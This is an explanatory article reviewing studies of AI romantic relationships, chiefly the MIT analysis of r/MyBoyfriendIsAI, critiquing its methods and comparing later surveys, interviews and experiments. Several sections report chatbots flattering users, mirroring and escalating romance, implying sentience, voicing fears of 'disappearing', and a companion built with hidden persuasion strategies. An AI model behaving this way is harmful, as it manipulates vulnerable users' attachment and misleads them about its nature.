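# Constanze Albrecht and colleagues' finding that AI romances often begin unintentionally with general-purpose chatbots

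## What is the study, and how was it done?

In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues found that members of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners named ChatGPT as the chatbot they were in a relationship with far more often than any app built for romance. Among members who described how their relationship began, more said they had drifted into it while using the chatbot for work, for fun or out of curiosity than said they had gone looking for it.

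General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots sold for many tasks. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for friendship, romance or role-play. According to Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, Replika users could pay to upgrade to "Romantic Partner", which unlocked new topics and voice calls and let them change the character's avatar.

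ChatGPT offered no such upgrade, so its users created the character themselves. *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by Oman Observer, describes a married woman in her twenties who goes by Ayrin on Reddit. In ChatGPT's custom instructions, which are standing text entered in its settings, she told it to respond as her boyfriend, to be dominant and protective, and to end every sentence with emojis. Her character was called Leo. A character like Leo is an AI companion, whatever kind of product it runs on.

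### The forum

Ayrin later created r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where she posted her favourite conversations with Leo and explained how she had got ChatGPT to behave that way. The forum also welcomes people with AI girlfriends, best friends and non-binary partners.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues date the forum's founding to December 2024. The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, gives 1 August 2024, which better fits the Times's account of a romance that began that summer. The discrepancy matters little to the results, because the forum had only a couple of hundred members at the start of 2025.

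The forum then grew fast. Information Age's *Genuine connection Chris says AI wife improved his life* reported 1,000 members in April 2025 and over 5,300 in July. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give more than 27,000 at the time of their study, and the Times gave 39,000 in December. (*Large Language Lovers* (2026), a later study of the same forum, gives over 75,000, but this may be a count of weekly visitors, which the Times put at more than double the membership.) The jump after July coincided with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August, and the change of model upset many people with companions on ChatGPT. One member said they found the forum during the changeover through a hateful post on another subreddit. The forum was therefore larger and probably more agitated in the last weeks of the study's data than in the first months.

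Some of the forum's strict rules affect what a researcher can find there. The forum admits only adults and bans AI characters that look like minors. Members must write at least 95% of each post themselves, except in threads set aside for AI-generated text. Rule 8, which the members voted for, forbids discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious. A moderator named Chris, who has a ChatGPT companion called Sol, told Information Age that some early members had insisted that their AIs were conscious or even had "telepathic abilities", and that the moderators wanted to stay with "observable reality and technological limitations". The Justice's writer is more critical of the rule, saying that moderators create an echo chamber by deleting the offending posts and banning the people who write them.

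The 95% rule helps the study because it means the posts are mostly members' own words, not their chatbots'. Because of Rule 8, anyone convinced that a companion is conscious either keeps quiet about it or has the post removed, so the forum is a poor place to learn how common that belief is.

### The researchers

Pat Pataranutaporn, the first author, is an assistant professor at the MIT Media Lab. Constanze Albrecht is the fourth of six authors. The project page for *My Boyfriend is AI* lists her as a graduate student, along with Sheer Karny, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and Auren Liu. Liu is in a joint Harvard–MIT programme in health sciences and technology. The last author, Pattie Maes, is a professor of media technology.

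Albrecht is a doctoral researcher in the lab's Cyborg Psychology group. Her MIT Media Lab profile, *Constanze Albrecht*, describes work between neuroscience and AI, particularly recommendation systems that use brain activity to infer what a person wants. Relationships with chatbots are not her main field. She has a master's degree in neuro-informatics and bachelor's degrees in engineering science and psychology, and did a research internship at Neuralink, the brain-implant company.

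Albrecht's connection with the finding comes largely from one press article. The journalist Rhiannon Williams interviewed her for the MIT Technology Review article *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, published in September 2025. "People don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots," Albrecht said. She said the systems' emotional intelligence is good enough to trick people who only wanted information into forming a bond, and concluded that "it could happen to all of us who interact with the system normally".

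That goes further than the data support. Everyone in the sample was already posting on a forum about AI relationships, so the posts can show how such people say their relationships began, but not how many ordinary users form one. The study also did not test the claim about emotional intelligence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that their design cannot establish causes, and that members' explanations may confuse the effects of the technology with those of their personalities and circumstances. They also say they want to understand and destigmatise these relationships, not treat them as an illness.

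### Collecting the posts

The researchers used Reddit's official programming interface, which lets software download posts in bulk, to collect 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025. They took the top-ranked posts, those that drew the most engagement from members. They had little choice, because the interface returns at most 1,000 posts per query, according to *Large Language Lovers*, so collecting even 1,506 would have taken more than one query. That later study, conducted between October and December 2025, analysed 41,867 posts and comments.

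Ranking posts by popularity favours dramatic stories, such as an engagement ring or a sudden rejection by an AI husband, over stories of a companion slowly becoming boring. Ayrin, for example, found that Leo had started agreeing with everything she said. She spent less and less time on the chats, and by the end of March 2025 she was barely using ChatGPT, with no break-up to post about. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent sensational experiences and may miss people who had a bad time and left, and that a forum that welcomes happy stories will collect more of them.

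The unit of analysis is the post, so a member with several popular posts can count several times. Pataranutaporn and colleagues often report percentages of "users", but the figures are percentages of posts.

### Sorting the posts into themes

In the first half of the analysis, the researchers looked at what members write about, without fixing the categories in advance. They joined each post's title to its text and used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small language model, to turn the result into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text's meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, so two posts about wedding rings land near each other, and a post about lost chat history lands farther away.

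A clustering procedure then divided the points into groups. Someone has to decide how many groups there should be, and the researchers used a common rule of thumb, the elbow method. For any number of groups K, one measures the distance from each post to the centre of its group, squares it, and adds up the squares:

W(K) = sum over all posts of (distance to the centre of the post's group)²

A small W means tight groups. But W keeps falling as K rises, and reaches zero when every post has its own group, so the smallest W doesn't show how many groups to use. The researchers computed W for every K from 3 to 20. They found the elbow at K = 6, where the curve bends most sharply and adding more groups starts to reduce W much less.

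The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, sample posts from each group. The model wrote a title, a summary and a few keywords for each group, which the researchers reviewed. They repeated the clustering within each group to find smaller topics.

| Theme | Share of posts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Couple photos and other images | 19.85% | Generated portraits, imaginary trips, anniversary pictures |
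| ChatGPT-specific discussions | 18.33% | Tips on custom instructions, lost memory, glitches |
| Dating and romance | 17.00% | Falling in love, marriage, telling the family |
| Coping with model updates and loss | 16.73% | Comparisons of old and new models, grief, backups |
| Partner introductions | 16.47% | First posts that present a companion and tell how the two met |
| Community support | 11.62% | Thanks, reassurance, answers to critics |

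In their abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues say the first two themes dominate the discussion. This overstates the result, because six equal themes would each have a 16.7% share, and the largest theme's share is about three points higher.

### Classifying each post

The researchers used classifiers to study how relationships began, which the themes do not show. Classifiers here are instructions for a language model to sort each post into set categories. The researchers wrote 19, drawing on the themes and earlier research, and ran them with Claude Sonnet 4. For each post, the model received the full text, detailed instructions for every classifier and a fixed answer format. Some classifiers allowed only one answer per post, such as the stage of the relationship, while others allowed several, such as the harms a member reported.

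Most posts leave most questions unanswered, so the results depend heavily on how the categories treat missing information. For example, Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their overview that 72.1% of users are single, but their detailed results give 72.1% as the share of posts whose writers were single or didn't mention a human partner. That group would include someone who posted a picture of an AI boyfriend and didn't mention a husband, so the true share of single people could be a good deal lower.

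It would therefore help to know what instructions the model was given for classifying the entry pathway, the study's label for how a person came to have an AI companion. If one member opened ChatGPT out of curiosity about AI and another out of curiosity about AI girlfriends, we could then tell which of them counted as unintentional. Pataranutaporn and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full prompts, but the online versions of the paper end with the list of references. The entry pathway is also missing from their list of the 19 classifiers, though the results include figures for it. It may belong under "usage patterns".

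A later version of the paper might fill the gap. Williams reported in September 2025 that the paper was in peer review. The manuscript uses the template for the April 2026 meeting in Barcelona of CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. That doesn't show the paper was accepted, and the Media Lab's publication entry for *My Boyfriend is AI* lists no conference or journal. The researchers planned to release the anonymised posts once the paper was accepted, which would let anyone repeat the sorting.

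### Checking one model against another

The researchers gave the same task to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to see whether the answers depended on the choice of model. They compared the two sets of answers using one measure for the single-answer classifiers and another for the rest.

For single answers they used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. Suppose that both models rate how human each member believes the companion to be. The correlation is 1 if they put the posts in the same order, from least to most, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The average across the classifiers was 0.516, which means that the models' orders were moderately similar, not that the models gave the same answer for 51.6% of posts.

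Spearman's correlation is an odd choice for some of these classifiers. It makes sense for risk, which runs from low to high, but types of post have no natural order, so the correlation depends on the arbitrary numbering of the categories. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, would have suited the post-type classifiers better.

For the classifiers that allowed several answers, the researchers measured agreement between the two models with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both models chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If Claude marks a post as reporting reduced loneliness, and GPT-5-nano marks it as reporting both reduced loneliness and better self-understanding, they share one label out of two and score 0.5. The average score was 0.506, close to the score in this example.

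Pataranutaporn and colleagues call both results moderate, which seems fair. Some of the disagreement may come from GPT-5-nano, a small model that probably interprets long, emotional posts less accurately than Claude does. The comparison can't show whether this is so, because it only checks the models against each other, and the researchers report no hand-labelled set of posts. They also give only averages. Two models should rarely disagree about whether a post contains the word "ChatGPT", but deciding whether somebody had meant to find a partner takes interpretation, and agreement on that question could be well below the average.

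## How often did these relationships begin unintentionally?

The MIT researchers' classifier found that only 16.7% of the 1,506 posts by members, or about 251, described how the relationship began. About 154 posts (10.2% of the total) described an unintentional start and about 98 (6.5%) an intentional one, or roughly 61% and 39% of the posts that gave an origin.

| How the relationship began | Share of all posts | Approximate number | Share of posts with an origin |
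|---|---|---|---|
| **Unintentionally** | 10.2% | 154 | 61% |
| From work or other tasks | 6.6% | 99 | 40% |
| From entertainment | 1.8% | 27 | 11% |
| From general curiosity | 1.5% | 23 | 9% |
| **Intentionally** | 6.5% | 98 | 39% |
| Seeking a relationship | 2.3% | 35 | 14% |
| Seeking relief from loneliness | 1.2% | 18 | 7% |
| Seeking therapeutic support | 1.1% | 17 | 7% |
| After a bereavement or other loss | 0.3% | 5 | 2% |
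| Out of concern for safety | 0.3% | 5 | 2% |
| **No origin given** | 83.3% | 1,255 | |

The listed reasons fall a little short of the totals, most noticeably for intentional starts, where about 20 posts have no published reason.

The researchers also give two figures for people who drifted into a relationship from practical tasks. They attribute the whole 10.2% to "productivity-focused interactions" in their overview, but give 6.6% in their detailed results. The detailed figure is almost certainly right, since entertainment and curiosity account for most of the difference. They also write in the overview that "AI companionship rarely begins intentionally", which is too strong when 39% of the posts that gave an origin described an intentional start.

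The unintentional share could be anything from about half to more than four-fifths, depending on what counts as intending a relationship. If all the curiosity posts counted as intentional, because the writers may have been curious about AI romance itself, the split would narrow to 52% against 48%. But the intentional group also includes people who wanted therapeutic support or relief from loneliness, and some of them may have had no thought of romance. Only 14% of the posts with an origin came from people who had explicitly gone looking for a relationship.

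Classification errors could also change the result. The researchers report no agreement figure for this classifier, and the two categories would tie if about 28 posts, or one in nine of those with an identified origin, moved from unintentional to intentional. For that to happen, the errors would have to be mostly in one direction.

A later study, Fabes's *Me and My Bot* (2026), had three language models sort 5,504 posts from AI companion forums. All three agreed on whether a post concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot only 60% of the time (Cohen's kappa was 0.49). That should be easier to judge than what someone had intended months earlier. But Fabes also coded 125 posts by hand and matched the models on about 87% of the codes, so models that disagree with one another can still produce a reasonable majority answer.

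### The 93.5% claim

*AI is not a Tool. It's a Relationship*, a newsletter essay from Future Human Lab, gives a much higher unintentional share of 93.5% and attributes it to an MIT analysis of over 27,000 members. The forum had that many members, but the researchers did not analyse that many people or posts. The 93.5% seems to come from subtracting the 6.5% of posts that described an intentional start from 100%. That calculation counts all 1,255 posts that gave no origin as unintentional, including any that only shared a portrait of a companion or complained about lost chat history.

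The number does have a proper use, as an upper limit. If every writer who gave no origin had started unintentionally, the share would be

10.2% + 83.3% = 93.5%

If everyone who didn't tell their origin story had started their relationship on purpose, the share that began unintentionally would be 10.2%. The posts alone don't establish how much higher the actual share might be. The 61% figure assumes that people who told their origin story resemble those who didn't.

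These relationships may have begun unintentionally less often than members report. Many of the origin stories come from posts in which members introduce their companions to the forum, usually after reading it for a while. The MIT researchers found that these introductions follow recognisable scripts and that members repeatedly stress that they never sought an AI companion. The researchers suggest that such stories let members present themselves as rational people who discovered love rather than people who settled for an artificial substitute. Some members also directly reject the stereotype that they are lonely. "I'm not lonely," one wrote, before listing family, hobbies and a fulfilling job.

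Fabes makes the same point about AI companion forums generally, that people who describe a relationship in public are also managing how others see them and building an identity. On a forum that outsiders mock, a member who had gone looking for an AI girlfriend would have less reason to say so. An unexpected romance may also make a more popular story, and the researchers collected only top-ranked posts.

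The stories could still be true, but members often tell them long after the relationship began. About 30% of posts came from people who had used their companion for more than six months, and someone who has been happily attached for that long may not remember exactly what they wanted from the first conversation. Repeated posting is probably a smaller problem here than elsewhere in the study, because members have less reason to tell an origin story twice than to share another picture.

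### ChatGPT's lead over companion apps

The platform figures look like stronger evidence. ChatGPT or another OpenAI system was the companion's platform in 36.7% of posts, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. The OpenAI figure is almost nine times that of Character.AI and Replika combined, a gap too large to be explained by a few misclassified posts.

It's less clear what the lead means. The MIT researchers suggest that members may value sophisticated conversation over romantic features, or that people with companions on other products post elsewhere. The second explanation is plausible, because Fabes drew posts from separate forums for Replika, Character.AI, Nomi, Kindroid, Chai and Paradot, all companion or role-play products. Someone in love with a Replika character has a more obvious place to post than r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

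ChatGPT also has far more users. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* reports 810 million a week, while *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports over 20 million a month for Character.AI. On those numbers, ChatGPT had about 40 times as many users but only 14 times as many mentions on the forum. Relative to its user base, Character.AI was mentioned almost three times as often, even though its users have a forum of their own. The comparison is rough because the user counts come from different sources and cover different periods, but it is enough to show that ChatGPT can dominate the forum without being more likely than a companion app to lead any given user into a romance.

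The MIT researchers don't report how the ways relationships began differed by platform. Their results show that many members used ChatGPT and that many started unintentionally, but not that the ChatGPT users were the ones who started unintentionally. Press coverage has merged the two findings. *MIT studies AI romantic bonds in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI group* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that "most relationships began unintentionally via general-purpose tools". Williams was more careful, writing that many of the forum's members had formed their relationships unintentionally and treating the choice of chatbot as a separate result.

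### Could it happen to anyone?

Albrecht's remark that this "could happen to all of us" is about everyone who uses a chatbot, so the relevant evidence is how often ordinary users form such bonds. Recent surveys show that emotional use of general assistants is common. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of those people, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the bot a friend. The university says the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults in May 2026 to find 1,000 such users.

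This broad category includes people who ask for advice on important life issues or rehearse a difficult conversation, as well as people who would be unhappy to lose their bot. Even the 9% are describing friendship, and the figure doesn't show how many of them would call it love.

British results are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, polled 2,000 people and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, according to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*. Only 5% used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. eWeek adds that general assistants accounted for nearly six in ten emotional interactions. This is better evidence than the forum that people take their feelings to general assistants more than to companion apps, because the institute didn't recruit its respondents from a community of people with AI partners. The habit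 also seems to be growing. In July 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* described users increasingly turning to AI for personal support, advice and companionship.

Figures for romance are harder to interpret. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly interacted with a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. That wording better describes people who chose a romantic chatbot than people whose romance began unintentionally. The paper also cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Many students at a school could know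 of the same case, so this figure doesn't measure the share of students in such relationships.

None of these surveys measures how many people who open a general assistant for ordinary reasons end up in a romance with it, which is the figure needed to assess Albrecht's remark. The forum has 27,000 members, about one for every 30,000 weekly ChatGPT users, but most people with AI partners have probably never joined, so the true rate could be many times higher. The origin stories show that a romance can happen to someone who wasn't looking for one, but not how likely this is for most users.

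### What later interviews found

Interviewers can ask everyone how the relationship began, whereas posts may not mention it. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues at the University of Toronto interviewed 13 people with AI companions for 60 to 80 minutes each. (This appears to be the same study as *Large Language Lovers*, since the size and dates of the Reddit data match.) None of the 13 reported intending a romance at first. They had started with job applications, work advice, creative writing or role-play, and some had been hesitant about the technology.

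None of the 13 people in the Toronto study had intended a romance, which is fewer than the MIT figures would predict. If 39% of people with AI companions had started intentionally, a random group of 13 would include none of them only about once in 600 tries. The two teams probably counted different things. The Toronto team reported whether people had intended a romance, while the MIT category of intentional starts also includes people who wanted comfort or therapeutic support. Only 14% of the MIT group were explicitly seeking a relationship, and at that rate zero out of 13 would occur about once in seven tries, which is unremarkable.

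The interviewees weren't a random sample, though. The researchers recruited them through a survey advertised on Discord, TikTok and four Reddit forums, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and by messaging TikTok users who posted about AI companionship. Many of the 13 therefore came from communities where stories of unplanned romance are common, and the study is only partly independent of the MIT one.

The Toronto interviews are also a reason to be cautious about "all of us". Six of the 13 participants cited past trauma, such as the loss of a loved one, when explaining why the relationship worked for them. Eight mentioned, without being asked, that they had ADHD or autism. People who volunteer for a long interview about an AI partner may be unusual in other ways too, but these participants don't look like a cross-section of ChatGPT's users. Some people may be much more likely than others to drift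 into a relationship.

Chen and Hiniker at the University of Washington found more people who had turned to AI because something was missing from their lives. They interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, in the spring and summer of 2026, and 12 of them also completed a diary of key moments from their chats. The participants talked about loneliness, unsupportive families, exam stress and fantasies they wanted to explore. Some had also seen AI companions recommended on social media.

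Only six of the 16 participants used general assistants, so the study is mainly about companion and role-play apps. Chen and Hiniker quote three participants on social media recommendations, and all three used companion or role-play apps. One had seen a TikTok user showing her conversation with an AI companion, and another had watched a YouTuber try out Character.AI.

The interviews also show why the platform people chose is a poor guide to whether they intended to start a relationship. One man seems to have deliberately set up a relationship on ChatGPT with a goddess who could do anything, while a woman using Replika traced her relationship to an evening when she vented about a mathematics exam.

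Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults from Asia, Europe and North America, recruited between April and July 2025, who used a mix of general assistants, companion apps and role-play platforms. Sixteen had begun out of curiosity, either about the technology or after seeing other people interact with AI on social media, and one had set out to date an AI.

Not all sixteen count as accidents, because a person who tries a chatbot after watching videos of someone else's AI boyfriend has some idea of what might happen. Six participants more clearly described drifting into a relationship as playful or practical exchanges gradually became personal. One had asked ChatGPT for workout advice, and another had wanted help with legal research. A third, who used the companion app Nomi, said he "didn't really know what I was getting into".

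INGENIO, a research institute in Valencia, has announced a study of 17 people in romantic relationships with AI. The announcement ends with a reference to the paper by Ma and colleagues and describes the same study, so it isn't further confirmation.

The Washington and Toronto results can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because people can have an emotional need, whether or not they have noticed it, without opening a chatbot to meet it. The woman who asked for workout advice was in an unhappy marriage, so she may have strongly needed affection without planning to get it from ChatGPT. Several of the people in Toronto likewise said that their companions met emotional needs that their friends and families did not, though none had planned a romance. Ma and colleagues write that romantic feelings sometimes grew out of practical use or play rather than an emotional need.

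A person can therefore be lonely or discontented and still begin a relationship with an AI unintentionally. Chen and Hiniker mostly explain why their participants wanted what the chatbot offered. The MIT figures are about whether people knew they were looking for it, although the researchers blurred the distinction by counting loneliness as an intentional pathway.

Deliberate starts may also be becoming more common as more people hear about AI companions. Chris, the forum moderator who spoke to Information Age in 2025, first used ChatGPT for help with car restoration and music production, and called the connection with Sol "organic". But Chris's sister and her husband had both since asked for help setting up companions. Chris thinks people who learn about AI relationships from someone they know tend to try one on purpose, while people without that exposure are more likely to be surprised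 by one.

That is one moderator's impression, and no study has tracked whether the way these relationships begin has changed over time. It fits what participants in the Washington interviews said about TikTok and YouTube, although they used companion apps. The posts that the MIT researchers studied end in August 2025, before newspapers and magazines had reported the findings, and many of the relationships described in them began earlier. People who start now are much more likely to have heard that a chatbot can be a boyfriend, so a new count might well find a larger share of intentional starts.

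## How does ordinary use turn into a romance?

People who unintentionally begin a relationship with a chatbot mostly describe a gradual change. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI spent several months with a companion called Mac on creative projects, problem-solving, poetry and deep conversations before the relationship turned romantic. "I wasn't looking for an AI companion," the member wrote. Another, who had opened a ChatGPT account only out of curiosity, began adding emoji to messages, then "please" and "thank you", then terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote both accounts from posts in which members introduced their companions.

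A case from 2026 took longer to develop. Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who started using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She found Claude personable. In November 2025, she and Theodore, her customised version of Claude, confessed their love for each other. Vera said it "just kind of happened".

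Together, these accounts suggest a usual order. A task or creative project comes first, followed by small courtesies and endearments, talk about personal matters, a name, a recognisable personality and a declaration of love. Many couples then adopt the customs of human couples. One member's companion marked their two-month anniversary with a prompt for an image generator, which produced a picture of him. Another member announced an engagement after five months to a companion called Kasper, who had picked the ring from photos.

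This order is reconstructed from stories people told afterwards. The MIT researchers' classifier assigned each post a relationship stage, but they did not follow members from one stage to the next. The order also varies, since Vera chose her nickname for Theodore after the declaration, while the story of Edgar Bloom ends with the name. People telling a love story will probably pick out the moments such stories usually include. Those who got as far as endearments and then lost interest have little reason to join the forum, so the stories can't show how often one step leads to the next.

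### What the user contributes

Treating a chatbot's replies as coming from someone is a bigger change than saying "please" to it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that the researchers had built with hidden conversational strategies. One participant said that it had "a mind of its own". Day seemed more intentional to people when it kept asking how something had made them feel, which was a real pattern that the researchers had intended.

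Some people encourage this impression by leaving choices to the chatbot. Lee and colleagues report that two of the Toronto interviewees asked their companions to name themselves, out of respect for the companions' agency. Users can then see the name as evidence that somebody chose it.

Unmet needs give people a reason to keep talking. Vera's husband works a lot, her friends and family live in another country, and she has an autoimmune disorder. She described her options as "either talking to myself or the dogs, or talking to the chatbot." For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in AI romances, recruited mainly from the Chinese social platform rednote. Nineteen had considered their own emotional needs when designing a partner. One woman modelled hers on an ex-boyfriend. Another copied a man who had rejected her, and wrote into the prompt that he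 didn't like her back. Both women deliberately built a partner, so their cases are a better guide to what people want from an AI romance than to how an unplanned one starts.

Users also shape the chatbot's manner, often without technical skill. "When it drifts, say so. When it lands, affirm it," one forum member advised, adding that with enough feedback "it learns". The underlying model doesn't change during a chat, but it produces each reply from the conversation so far, so praise for a teasing line makes more teasing likely. Members then preserve what they like, so a turn of phrase that first appeared by chance can become part of a stable character. One suggested having the chatbot describe its own style in detail and pasting the description into the custom instructions. Two of the Toronto interviewees developed their instructions with the companion, typically after its personality had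 emerged, and another used instructions that the companion had written.

### What the chatbot contributes

Because chatbots mirror their users, it is hard to say who started a flirtation. One person in the Toronto study thought their companion was flirty because they were flirty themselves. Others remembered the chatbot making the first move. Chatbots suddenly called two of them "wife", one "husband" and one "boyfriend", and they experienced these moments as the start of the relationship. Three of those four had first used the chatbot for practical or creative tasks. Some companions also wrote about fears of "disappearing", which often strengthened the bond.

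These accounts are memories, and someone who had been writing affectionately for weeks might remember only the startling word. Chat logs are a better record of who said what first. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from 19 users. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

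The multiple of 7.4 appears to be an odds ratio, which overstates the change in probability when an event is fairly common. For example, if the chatbot normally had a 10% chance of expressing romantic interest within three messages, multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise that chance to about 45%, or four and a half times as high.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the usual rate covers all parts of the logs, including discussions of topics such as faster-than-light travel. Once a conversation has turned romantic, both sides will often make romantic remarks, no matter who began it. The result therefore shows that these chatbots commonly returned affection, but not that a user's remark caused the reply. It can't confirm the Toronto stories either, because the count starts only after the user has spoken.

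The 19 users were also far from typical. They came through a survey seeking people harmed by chatbots and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists had referred some of them. Moore and colleagues then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. If a chatbot had answered a declaration of love coolly and the user had moved on, the conversation would be unlikely to reach this collection. (The paper is inconsistent about how common romance was even here. It says in one place that all 19 logs contained romantic messages and in another that 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest. The higher figure may include logs in which only the chatbot did.)

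Agreeableness is easier to document. The same researchers found flattery or uncritical affirmation in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, although they also counted messages that merely summarised what the user said. When Science Focus showed answers from Teddy and another companion to Thao Ha, a psychologist who studies young people's relationships, she called them "overly positive and completely appreciative". But constant agreement doesn't suit everyone, and a chatbot that sometimes objects may seem more like a person. Ayrin lost interest in Leo after it began agreeing with everything, and some people in the Toronto study counted being "called out" by their companion as a milestone.

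A chatbot is also available at any hour and makes few demands. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees said he had to keep up an image with a human partner but could show an AI his laziness and shortcomings. He was moved when his companion brought up films and exhibitions they had discussed, because this made him feel that it "truly exists". Vera has to supply much of that continuity herself by uploading summaries of the relationship whenever she and Teddy talk.

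### Are people tricked?

Albrecht told Williams that the systems' emotional intelligence can "trick" people. If she meant that people come to believe the chatbot is conscious, many accounts contradict that. One forum member regularly asked a companion called Wren about its code and the probabilities behind its answers, and said that hearing about the mechanics was "actually what made me fall the way I did". A family therapist in the Toronto study loved her companion while accepting that he wasn't human and didn't love her back. One of the rednote users knew that hers was "just a server sitting somewhere", but said the butterflies in her stomach were "entirely real".

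Knowing how a chatbot works affects people differently. Another rednote user thought that constantly analysing the algorithm would ruin the romance. When Yun and colleagues revealed Day's strategies and the profiles it had built of its users, some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted.

Some people do wrongly believe that a chatbot is sentient. All 19 users in the chat-log study treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but the researchers had selected cases involving delusions, so the logs can't show how common the belief is among people with AI partners.

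Albrecht's explanation is more plausible if "trick" means that a warm manner can create attachment in people who weren't seeking it, whatever they believe about the machine. The main rival view is that the attachment comes mostly from the person's loneliness or curiosity, and that any reasonably fluent chatbot would be enough.

A survey in six European countries, reported by PsyPost, gives some support to the loneliness view. It found a significant association between loneliness and the use of social chatbots in France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Users also reported poorer mental well-being in all six countries. But these are correlations, so loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both.

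Curiosity clearly draws people to AI romance. Of the 30 people in the rednote study, 21 mentioned Lisa, an influencer who had posted about her romance with a ChatGPT persona called DAN. The researchers recruited on the platform that made Lisa famous, so the number is probably higher than it would be elsewhere. Curiosity explains less well why people stay. One participant kept abandoning AI partners because she disliked their voices, including one that sounded too "greasy" in English and foreign in Chinese.

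### Experiments on attachment

An experiment can separate the chatbot's influence from the user's by randomly assigning people to chatbots. Lonely and curious people should then be spread evenly across the groups, so any consistent difference between groups should come from the chatbot.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, who included three of the authors of the Reddit study and four people from OpenAI, assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither choice had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. (The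 first version of the paper had reported some differences between conditions.)

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use may do harm, or people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. The trial can't show which, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. The trial is also a weak test of Albrecht's explanation, because an engaging voice is only one part of a warm manner and every group used a chatbot.

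Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship through behaviour such as using humour, simulating emotion, claiming lived experiences, disclosing things about itself and expressing interest in the user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

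A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, which is a set of numbers that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking replies, and added it in different amounts:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it seeks a relationship most strongly, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. A user can't override the vector as easily as a written instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

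In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with a chatbot that either could or couldn't draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. (The match with the number of Reddit posts is a coincidence.)

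| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The chatbot's manner therefore increases attachment regardless of the user's own characteristics, which is good evidence for the milder reading of Albrecht's remark. However, the researchers varied how warm the chatbot sounded, not how well it understood emotions, so "emotional intelligence" may be the wrong name for the cause.

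Attachment peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, perhaps because effusive emotion and claims of a past life put people off. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score 100 commercial and open models for relationship-seeking, and estimated that the typical 2025 release was at about λ = 0.28. On that estimate, ordinary assistants were closer to the level that produced the most attachment than to the coldest version, which may help explain how people grow attached to products that weren't sold as partners.

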